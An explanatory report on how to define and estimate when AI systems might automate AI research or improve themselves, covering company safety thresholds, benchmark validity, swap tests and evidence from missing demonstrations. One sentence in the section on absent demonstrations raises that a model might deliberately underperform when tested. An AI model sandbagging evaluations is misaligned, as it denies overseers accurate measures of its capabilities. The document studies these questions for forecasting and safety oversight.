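# Measuring readiness for frontier AI research capabilities that have not yet been demonstrated

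## What "readiness" means when the capability has not been shown

AI research automation is the use of AI to do some or all of the work of developing AI systems. By 2026 it was routine at the leading AI companies, whose researchers hand much of their programming to coding agents (language models that write and run software over many steps). Nobody outside those companies has yet seen an AI system do the whole job, which would mean choosing a research question and pursuing it for months, or developing a successor model without human direction. A target capability is an ability of this sort, stated with its conditions, such as project length and the amount of human help. A readiness estimate is a dated judgement, with a range, of how close AI systems are to the target capability.

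In 1964 the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than people would bring an "intelligence explosion", because it could design better machines than its makers could. This mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors' ability to make further improvements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely.

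The readiness of an AI system is separate from the preparedness of a country or company, which people also call readiness. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) uses "governance readiness" for how well 24 countries have prepared their laws, institutions and incident reporting for the risks of advanced AI. That scale does not measure whether the systems a country is preparing for are years away or already in use.

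### The stages of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages, roughly following a 2024 study by the research institute Epoch AI.

Research begins with coming up with ideas and choosing which to pursue. A researcher may suspect that a change to the training method will raise performance, or wonder what causes some odd behaviour, but has enough computing power to investigate only a few such ideas. AI systems have shown some skill at choosing between ideas. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and others in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and in some cases beat human experts. However, picking the better of two ideas supplied by someone else is a much narrower task than deciding what a laboratory should work on next year.

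Designing an experiment to test an idea then involves writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data, and AI has made large gains in these tasks. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. One participant from a frontier company was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone.

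Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program. Large training runs are harder, since someone has to spread the work efficiently over many machines, watch for signs of failure and intervene while the run is in progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), a report on the company's own research, estimates that agents completed 79% of tasks alone when monitoring training runs and 35% when launching them.

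Analysis comes last, when researchers work out what the results mean and what to try next. AI tools already draw charts and pick out patterns across runs. Developers also use language models as judges on a massive scale, for instance to grade other models' solutions.

Toner and colleagues sort much the same work by job title. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide how to allocate computing power. Research engineers write code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. So far, AI has been useful mostly for the engineers' work. The division is rough. Chan and colleagues count coding as part of designing an experiment, while Toner and colleagues assign design to scientists and coding to engineers. Toner and colleagues also concede that there is little data on what AI research consists of. This matters for claims that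 AI now does some percentage of AI research, because there is no agreed list of activities to take the percentage of, and the list changes as people move from writing code to checking it.

### What AI systems have and have not shown

A capability counts as demonstrated once a documented test or real use has shown it and outsiders can examine the record. Several frontier companies report that AI generates most of their new code. But "no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors", according to Sarma, Steratore and colleagues in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a recent overview published in October 2026 by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute.

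A capability that has not been disclosed may already exist inside an AI company. These companies publish nothing systematic on how much of their research AI has taken over, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI-generated ideas. Their researchers also often work with new models before the public can.

In November, OpenAI reported that agents completed nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and it rated a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" for AI self-improvement under its own safety rules (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). These tasks are still far shorter than projects that take several months.

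Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) details the more telling part of the November report, which is about who had the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the researchers in charge of pretraining (the first, general phase of training) credited people with every idea they identified as central, and the models helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another took credit for the main idea but said it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

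TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists research judgement and experiment planning among the things that agents still do poorly. Help Net Security, reporting on OpenAI's data for January to August, notes that agents rarely did high-level planning. Both articles rely on OpenAI's account of its own staff and tools. Outsiders cannot rerun the tasks or question the researchers, so the figures are claims about a capability rather than a demonstration of it. Even if they are accurate, they do not describe a system that set its own agenda.

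### Direct measurements and proxies

Suppose a runner wants to know whether she can finish a marathon in under four hours. She can measure this directly by running one. If the race is months away, she can look at her time over ten kilometres. That time is a proxy, an observable result from which she can infer a different ability. The inference works fairly well because many thousands of people have run both distances and anyone can compare their times.

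No one has yet publicly tested whether an AI system can complete a months-long AI research project or develop its own successor. A direct measurement would give a system one of these tasks and have competent people judge the outcome. Until someone does that, estimates rest on coding tests, short experiments and company statistics, and there are no past cases from which to work out how those results translate into performance on the full task.

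Validity is how far the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test score, so a test can be valid for one interpretation and not for another. If a model fixes 80% of the bugs in a test set, the claim that it could do 80% of an engineer's job still needs separate evidence. Chan and colleagues point out that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out much of the rest of AI research, such as generating and ranking ideas. Toner and colleagues add that tests tend to use clean tasks because these are easier to set and grade. Real research has many "messy" tasks, with vague goals, a lot of background to absorb, other people to deal with and no obvious way to tell success from failure.

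Elicitation covers the tools, prompts, budget and training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A model may fail a task when given only a text prompt but pass it when given a code editor, more time and several attempts. A low score after careless elicitation is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Indicators also differ in whether they change before the thing they track (leading) or after it (lagging). Toner and colleagues class benchmarks as leading because a model can do a task before companies reorganise their work around it. Records of how companies use AI tend to lag, but they reflect real work. For example, a company that lays off junior research engineers and recruits scientists probably expects to automate the junior work soon, but if AI took over research quickly, it could sideline the staff before the hiring figures changed.

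Even the leading indicators may come late for the abilities that matter most. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks in levels, from engineering to conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas, then strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Full automation requires those levels, so there may be little data on them until shortly before it arrives. As a partial solution, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from one level to the next, which gives some evidence of when it will reach the top. This assumes that the step from experiments to ideas is comparable to the step from coding to experiments, which many sceptics would deny.

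### Who needs an estimate, and for what

Developers need to judge readiness because their own safety rules depend on it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists AI self-improvement as one of three tracked categories of dangerous capability and requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the High level. To apply a rule like this, a developer has to reach a verdict before any harm occurs, and usually before there is proof. Chan and colleagues mention two more decisions for developers: whether human review is keeping pace with the volume of AI output, and whether to put more money into safety research and oversight.

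Governments have to decide what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and where to set regulatory thresholds. They currently depend on information that companies volunteer, and Toner and colleagues warn that companies may share selectively, for example to attract investment. Some workshop participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally, but a strict legal duty to report could put the companies' lawyers in control of those conversations. One option is for companies to give sensitive details to the government in confidence and publish a more general account.

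Forecasters want to know whether the rate of AI progress will change. Two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, explain that they are interested in recursive self-improvement because they need to forecast capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years and might now accelerate. If AI does speed up AI research, capabilities will arrive earlier than a straight-line extension of the past trend predicts.

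These users need different estimates. A developer about to release a model needs the probability that it has already passed a threshold, while a legislator whose bill will take two years to take effect needs to know what systems may be able to do by then.

### Why new data may not settle the dispute

Workshop participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people in every domain, or slower progress that levels off while AI still falls short of people in at least some key areas. Toner and colleagues found that the two groups often talked past each other because they understood differently how research works.

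In the "explosion" picture, AI automates a growing share of the work, and each improvement helps produce the next. A productivity gain of perhaps 20% grows to tenfold and then a hundredfold, and obstacles don't last long because everything moves faster. In the "fizzle" picture, automation grows in the same way, but computing power and other inputs yield too little scientific progress to keep the process compounding, so capabilities level off fairly early.

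Others reason from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science about systems with more than one bottleneck. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest continues at its old speed, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

If AI does 90% of the work (*p*) 10 times faster (*s*), research as a whole goes about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would go at most 10 times faster, because people would still need as long as before for the remaining tenth. In another picture, the "expanding pie", researchers keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Progress may then be very fast while people remain central to it.

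OpenAI's estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Even if these estimates are accurate, the rise is consistent with two interpretations. Someone who expects an explosion would see *p* growing and a feedback loop starting, while someone who thinks in terms of Amdahl's law would see fast progress towards a ceiling imposed by the other tasks.

Toner and colleagues show how sceptics and optimists can each explain away the other's evidence. At the time of the workshop, frontier models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while an optimist could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and expect models to do better soon after somebody improved it. An optimist could also point to the rising share of tasks that AI can do, and a sceptic could reply that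 those tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so success at them is weak evidence that AI can do the rest. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

Their conclusion is about telling the views apart ahead of time, and they still want far more data. Some of that data would be evidence about the assumptions themselves. For example, if researchers kept having to take on new, hard-to-automate tasks as AI absorbed the old ones, the expanding pie view would become more plausible relative to the explosion view. For now, two forecasters with the same data can give very different dates, and a reader can judge between them only if each has stated which picture of research the estimate assumes.

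## Defining the research capability to be estimated

OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 dates from October 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible to have "a legitimate AI researcher" by the target date, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. OpenAI describes the goal as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Journalists have taken it to mean more. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) interprets it as AI that handles entire research projects by itself, and Fortune (2026) described a system that could set its own research questions. A system might fit OpenAI's description and neither of the others, so if a forecaster gives a 40% chance of "an automated AI researcher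 by 2028" without specifying a definition, nobody can say afterwards whether it happened.

"Recursive self-improvement" is also used with different meanings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says this has not happened. OpenAI uses it for the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI, which covers much weaker effects. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). He meant AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which is a looser definition than the one in *When AI builds itself*, so the two statements do not really conflict.

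### What a definition has to fix

A claim about a research capability can be shown to be false only if it specifies the task, its length, the human help allowed, the budget, the success rate, the judge and the date.

A research task is hard to separate from the human help given with it, because whatever people supply is no longer part of the task. Anthropic describes how its staff progress through different kinds of work, and "AI does research" could refer to any of them. A new employee gets a specified job, such as repairing a broken export button. Someone with more experience gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

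Whether AI agents have a research capability can depend on how it is defined, as an Anthropic experiment from April 2026 shows. The company gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured success as the share recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents therefore have the capability if its definition lets people supply the question and the measure of success, but not if the system must find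 the question itself or the finding must hold for the models a company sells.

Task length also needs a careful definition, as with the 800 hours. Many agents can work at once, and a single agent may be much faster or slower than a person, so running time is a poor measure of difficulty. The usual solution is to state how long the task would take a skilled person. It should also be clear how familiar that person is with the work, since someone who wrote the code can fix it sooner than a new hire.

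A budget has to cover money, computing power and the number of attempts. A system that succeeds once in a hundred attempts may still be useful for finding faster code, since a computer can time all hundred versions. The same success rate would be useless for experiments that each occupy a large cluster for a month. The required success rate alone can also determine whether a system meets the definition. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 35% of tasks that take a person four to eight hours. They would meet a definition that required completing a third of such tasks, but not one that required half.

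The definition also needs to specify who will judge the result and by what date. A company that grades its own system has an interest in the result, and a prediction without a deadline can remain unfulfilled forever without being proved wrong.

### The definitions in use

The best-known definitions come from companies' safety rules. The OpenAI thresholds below come from the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. They may soon change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Anthropic's thresholds come from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's come from its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, uses the "automated coder" as a milestone in its forecasts.

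| Definition | What AI must do | What remains vague | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research intern | Carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Success rate, budget and judge | Partly, by giving a released model similar tasks |
| OpenAI, automated AI researcher | Advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision, by March 2028 | Almost everything except the date | No |
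| OpenAI, High self-improvement | Help each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, relative to 2024 | How to measure the help | No |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | Surpass human research scientists, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | What counts as a generation | Only roughly, from public releases |
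| Anthropic, substitution | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | How to tell without replacing them | No |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling in the pace of AI progress | How large a part | The pace roughly, the cause no |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at a comparable total cost | How to judge the work | No |
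| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Make AI progress substantially faster than it was historically | How much faster | The pace roughly, the cause no |
| AI Futures, automated coder | Take over all the coding at a leading AI project | How to judge the work | Only if the project cooperates |

Outsiders can time public releases and test released models themselves, but they cannot see how much a model helps a company's staff. OpenAI says that it reached the research intern goal in September 2026, but it judged its own system using its own measurements.

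The High threshold is an example of how a company might turn vague wording into a question it can answer. Infobae reports that in an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. The poll question is close to the threshold's definition, but it measures preference rather than output. Researchers might prefer a model because it is always available and easy to work with, even if it produces less than the engineer would.

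Anthropic's acceleration threshold is the most carefully worded of these, partly because Anthropic has already had to correct it. An earlier version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which Anthropic acknowledged could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. The policy now specifies the first meaning and warns that doubling research inputs does not necessarily double progress.

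Doubling the overall rate of progress takes much more than doubling progress on algorithms. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency (how much a developer gets out of the same computing power) each grow threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold "effective scale-up". Doubling that rate means fitting two normal years of progress into one, which is an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled that year, algorithms would have to become 27 times more efficient. AI that only doubled the usual progress on algorithms would make them nine times more efficient, for a 27-fold scale-up overall, well short of the 81-fold threshold.

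Anthropic compares the new pace with what it would have expected and with the fastest pace it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. This guards against mistaking one good year for a lasting change. The rest of the test is looser. Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling, and it need only be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of it. This looseness suits a safety rule better than a forecast, because two people could accept the same data and disagree about whether the event had occurred.

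Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. By their definition, AI agents automate most of a laboratory's research and engineering once giving up the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. This comparison is easy to picture, but it measures how much the laboratory depends on the agents more than how much of the work they automate. Most laboratories would lose more productivity by giving up compilers (the programs that turn code into something a machine can run) than by losing half their staff, even though compilers don't do most of the research.

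Clymer and colleagues' second threshold is about agents that can quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. These limits are admirably specific, but the most direct test would be to let the agents try to reach those capabilities. Clymer and colleagues offer both thresholds as communication tools, not as triggers for action.

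### Five claims about self-improvement

Even if outsiders confirmed that AI progress had doubled in speed, they would not know whether AI had become better at improving AI. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes five claims that are easy to confuse. It considers loops in which an improver proposes changes to a system, a judge scores the results, and the loop keeps the changes that score well.

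The most modest claim is that the final system is better than the original. To support it, researchers need to compare the two on tasks that were not used to choose the changes. Scores from inside the loop are not enough, because picking the highest of many noisy scores produces an apparent gain even if nothing has improved.

Suppose a loop tries 99 worthless changes and accepts one whenever it beats the best score so far. If the scores differ only by independent random noise, the *i*th score has a 1/*i* chance of being the highest yet. Counting the original system as the first, the expected number of accepted changes is

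1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

If the noise is normally distributed, the last accepted score will exceed the original score by 2.51 standard deviations on average. With a standard deviation of two percentage points, the log will typically show about four apparent improvements and a total gain of five points, all due to noise. Chen and colleagues present this as a reference case because errors in real loops are often correlated.

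Testing on new tasks does not remove a bias that the final grader shares with the judge inside the loop. Suppose that judge favours long answers, and the system learns to write longer ones that gain six undeserved points from it. If the final grader has half that bias, the measured gain will be three points too high, even on new tasks.

Accumulation means that performance keeps rising from round to round. Showing this requires testing on the same tasks after each retained round. Repeatability means that the loop produces gains again when researchers restart it from the same point. To show this, they need to complete at least two full reruns and report how much the results vary. Testing one finished system many times does not show repeatability, because that system may have come from a lucky run.

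An improver is better than an earlier one if it produces better successors from the same starting point with the same resources. Compounding also requires these gains in the improver to grow over time. A few rounds of rising scores cannot establish compounding. Researchers would have to compare improvers repeatedly over a stated period and report the total resources used.

A loop can satisfy some of these claims without satisfying the others. It might reliably produce a large gain in its first round and none afterwards, in which case the result would be repeatable but the gains would not accumulate. Many useful systems have an improver that never changes. Such a loop can satisfy the first three claims, but the process is distinctively recursive only if the improver itself gets better.

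The swap test checks for one. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether this year's research agent is better than last year's at improving language models. The test would go as follows.

1. Make two identical copies of a language model, together with its training code and data.
2. Give one copy to last year's agent and the other to this year's.
3. Allow both agents the same computing power, time, number of attempts and human help.
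4. Let each agent produce an improved model.
5. Test both improved models on tasks that neither agent used, with a grader independent of the judges they used.
6. Repeat from the same start, or from several starting models chosen beforehand, and compare the average gains.

The copies have to be identical because two models with equal scores can differ in how easy they are to improve. In an example from Chen and colleagues, systems A and B both score zero, and any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If the old improver worked on A and the new one on B, the new one would look much better. In an ordinary run, the improver and the system change together, so a record of such runs, however long, is not enough to separate their effects.

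Some researchers instead compare a full run with one in which they freeze the improver. This comparison measures the value of letting the improver change over the whole run. It usually doesn't show which improver would do better from the same starting point, because the two runs soon reach different systems. Few of the 114 studies in Chen and colleagues' census included a true swap test.

The swap test also assumes that the improver can be separated from the system it improves, but an AI company may use its newest model to work on that same model. Both agents could instead work on a third, smaller model, though the result may not carry over to frontier models. None of the company thresholds in the table requires a swap test. Anthropic's comes closest to covering compounding because it includes whether the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration, but this is left to judgement.

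### Why technology readiness levels say little here

Engineers can rate a technology's maturity using NASA's technology readiness levels, which run from 1, where scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has worked in real missions. Level 3 requires a proof of concept, and level 4 requires components that work in a laboratory. By level 6 a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, and by level 7 it has worked in the environment where people will use it.

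Above the lowest readiness levels, a technology moves up mostly by being demonstrated. This makes the levels hard to inflate, but also coarse for a capability that nobody has demonstrated. AI systems can write research code and run experiments in controlled conditions, so an optimist and a sceptic might both put the automated researcher at level 4, even if the optimist expects the full system next year and the sceptic expects it in 2050. They disagree about how hard the remaining steps are, which the level doesn't measure.

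The scale also fits machines that engineers assemble from known parts, such as a rocket engine, whose pumps and valves they can test before joining them. There is no agreed list of parts for research ability, and further training might produce some of the missing ones without anyone building them separately.

### Epoch's list of research tasks

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of AI R&D tasks. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the American economy and the tasks they involve, and economists use it to estimate how much of each job AI could do. The O\*NET job closest to AI researcher has tasks such as analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

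Epoch AI's version divides research at a frontier company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. One category, running things, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of machines working and keeping models available to users. The team split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They also split tasks involving research taste into finer parts, because people disagree about how well AI handles them.

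They then rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person corrects and approves the result. Anthropic has since used this scale for its own research. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve work at level 4 without understanding it, so a high rating does not show that human supervision is effective.

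With this list, someone who sees a benchmark score rise can check which tasks the benchmark covers. A forecaster could also track the share of tasks that AI has automated, but that share can rise without any system improving. If AI has automated 30 of 60 tasks (50%) and the list's editors split ten of those 30 into two tasks each, the share rises to 40 of 70 (57%). A plain count also gives drawing a chart the same weight as choosing next year's research programme.

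The list also leaves out how the tasks fit together. If a project has 20 steps and an agent succeeds at each 95% of the time, it will complete the project only about 36% of the time, assuming errors are independent and nobody fixes them. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so they may do better, but ratings for individual tasks cannot show how much better.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are subjective and that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to automate to start an intelligence explosion. Some tasks on its list may be unnecessary. For example, people write memos to tell colleagues what they found, but AI systems might share results in another way. AI might also advance by a route that does not resemble human research, in which case a list based on human workflows would miss it.

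### From slogan to testable statement

For example, the strongest reading of "automated AI researcher", which combines Harvey's and Fortune's, is a system that chooses its own question and carries out the whole project. This defines the task but makes its length harder to specify, because nobody can say how long a project will take before it has been chosen. One solution is to give a human researcher the same broad area and three months to work on it. The human should not use AI agents, since otherwise the test would partly compare the system with itself.

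OpenAI's "human supervision" could mean anything from an emergency stop to daily advice. For this definition, people may halt the system or refuse a dangerous action, but they may not suggest what to try. The budget can borrow Anthropic's factor of five. A success rate of one half asks whether the system matches an experienced person about as often as not. The judges should come from outside the company and should not know who did which project. This is harder than it sounds, because AI systems often write in a recognisable style, so an editor might have to rewrite all the reports. With OpenAI's own target as the date, the statement reads:

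> Outsiders choose 20 broad areas of AI research. In each area, the best AI system available on 31 March 2028 and an experienced human researcher without AI agents separately choose a question, run experiments and report the result. The human has three months. Each gets one attempt and the same computing power for experiments, and the system costs at most five times as much to run as the human costs to employ. Nobody advises the system after it starts. If someone runs this test, independent judges who do not know which report is which will rate the system's result at least as highly as the human's in 10 or more areas.

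If the system succeeds on only nine of the 20 projects, this statement is false. Twenty projects are a small sample. A system that matches the human half the time would fail the test about four times in ten, and one that matches the human only 35% of the time would pass about one time in eight. Yet 20 projects already require five years of skilled human work, plus the experiments. The words "if someone runs this test" separate the forecast about ability from the forecast about whether anyone will pay for the test, but they leave the statement unresolved if nobody runs it.

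A more basic objection to precision comes from one of the 25 AI researchers whose interviews Bodkin and colleagues cite. This researcher argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it captures the intelligence explosion that people fear. The statement above could miss what matters in either direction. A system could pass while research goes no faster, because computing power for experiments remains scarce. Or every system could fail because it needs an hour of human advice a week, while companies provide that hour and research accelerates anyway.

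A vaguer definition would only hide this problem. It is better to write several versions of the definition, each changing one condition, and estimate a date for each. A forecaster could allow an hour of human advice a week in one version and shorten the project to one month in another. If the advice brings the expected date forward by two years and the shorter project by two months, the forecast depends mainly on how much a little human judgement helps.

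## What the lack of a demonstration does and does not show

There are four possible explanations for why nobody has publicly demonstrated a capability. AI systems may lack it. They may have it, but nobody has properly tried to elicit it. A company may have seen it and told no one. Or no available test could detect it. Several of these can be true at once, and we would expect different evidence from each.

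| Why nobody has shown it | Evidence for this explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems lack the ability | Skilled testers make many varied attempts with good tools, and the systems keep failing | Better tools or a larger budget turn failures into successes |
| Nobody has tried properly | Attempts are few, or use old models, small budgets or poor tools | Results stay the same when testers fix these problems |
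| Someone has shown it only in private | Companies have much stronger models than the ones they sell | Outside auditors test the internal models and see the same failures |
| No available test could detect it | Scores are at their ceiling, or test tasks are much shorter than the target project | A suitable test exists, and skilled people pass it |

For the most advanced kinds of research, a suitable test may well not exist. METR's time horizons (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate) have already reached the limit of what its tasks can measure. A model might also deliberately underperform when tested.

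### How much silence should count

The lack of a demonstration is strong evidence against an ability only if a demonstration would probably have appeared by now if the ability existed. *Missing data as data* uses burglaries as an example. If 99% of a city's residents respond and none of them reports a burglary, burglaries are probably rare. If only 10% respond, the lack of reports is much weaker evidence.

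Suppose a forecaster starts out 50% confident that current systems can complete a three-month research project. Let *d* be the chance that the public would have seen a demonstration by now if they could. Assuming that a system without the ability never appears to succeed, the forecaster's confidence after seeing no demonstration should be

(1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*)

If *d* is 90%, confidence falls from 50% to 9%. But *d* may be much lower. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone has made a serious attempt, a 70% chance that the judges would recognise a success, and a 50% chance that the company would publish it. Multiplying these gives a *d* of 14%, and confidence falls only to 46%.

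The value of *d* also depends on the ability. Millions of people use coding agents, so if a model could fix a common kind of bug, somebody would notice within days. Very few people can pay for a three-month AI research project, and most of them work at companies with reasons to keep the result secret.

### What a run of failures rules out

Recorded failures are better evidence than silence because they put a limit on the success rate. Doctors face a similar problem when no patient in a small trial has a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the highest rate that is still compatible with seeing no cases. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of *n* independent failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

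*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After two failures the bound is 78%, and after 20 it is 14%. The two AI-written papers that human researchers rejected in a July 2026 test are therefore compatible with a fairly high success rate. But 78% is not a good estimate of that rate, because two failures are more likely at lower rates.

Testers need five failures and no successes to bring the bound below 50%, 29 failures to bring it below 10%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

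The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Repeated runs of one model on one problem usually violate these assumptions. If a missing tool causes every failure, 20 failed runs provide little more evidence than one, and the bound after one failure is 95%. The tasks also have to be a fair sample of the target capability, and the judges have to recognise success. The bound applies only to the system that failed, with the tools it had, so those failures don't count towards the bound for a new model.

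When a medical study finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. Duration matters in AI testing too. If testers stop an agent after a day, they have not seen it fail at a three-month project.

There have been no public attempts at months-long projects, so there is no bound on the success rate. "No AI system has done this" therefore mostly reflects a lack of trying, at least in public, rather than a record of failure.

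### Why a long project can appear suddenly

Even if today's systems do lack the ability, they may be close to having it, because a small improvement on each step of a project can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole project. In a project with ten required steps, a system that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the project only 35% of the time (0.9^10), again assuming that errors are independent and nobody fixes them. At 99% per step, it completes the project 90% of the time.

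The jump is sharper for longer projects. A system whose error rate starts at 10% per step and halves every year would at first complete about one 100-step project in 38,000. It would complete 0.6% after one year, 8% after two years, 28% after three and 53% after four. Someone who watched only for finished projects would see almost nothing for two years and then a rapid rise, although the system had improved at a steady rate. If the system could catch some of its own mistakes, the rise would come sooner.

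The same arithmetic can also support scepticism. If the system always fails at one necessary step, such as noticing that the original question was a bad one, its success rate on the whole project stays at zero however reliable it becomes at the other 99 steps.

A single bottleneck can also limit how much faster research goes. By Amdahl's law, AI that did 80% of the work instantly would make research at most five times faster:

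1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

If AI did 80% of the work on a 50-week project instantly, the project would still take ten weeks. That would only just be fast enough for OpenAI's Critical threshold, under which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If AI did its share ten times faster, instead of instantly, the overall speed-up would be about 3.6 times. A company could therefore truthfully announce that AI does 80% of its research and still be well short of the threshold.

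The last parts of the work to be automated add the most speed. Automating 90% of the work instead of 80% doubles the maximum speed-up, from fivefold to tenfold. As Toner and colleagues point out, when nobody has seen a major bottleneck, it is hard to know whether none exists or one has not yet begun to matter. Computing power could be one, because even a perfect researcher has to wait for experiments to finish.

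### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, both published on the same day in September 2026.

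The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and control over its steps. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for it. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. ARC Prize tested both harnesses with different amounts of reasoning.

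| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

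OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed the effect was real and large.

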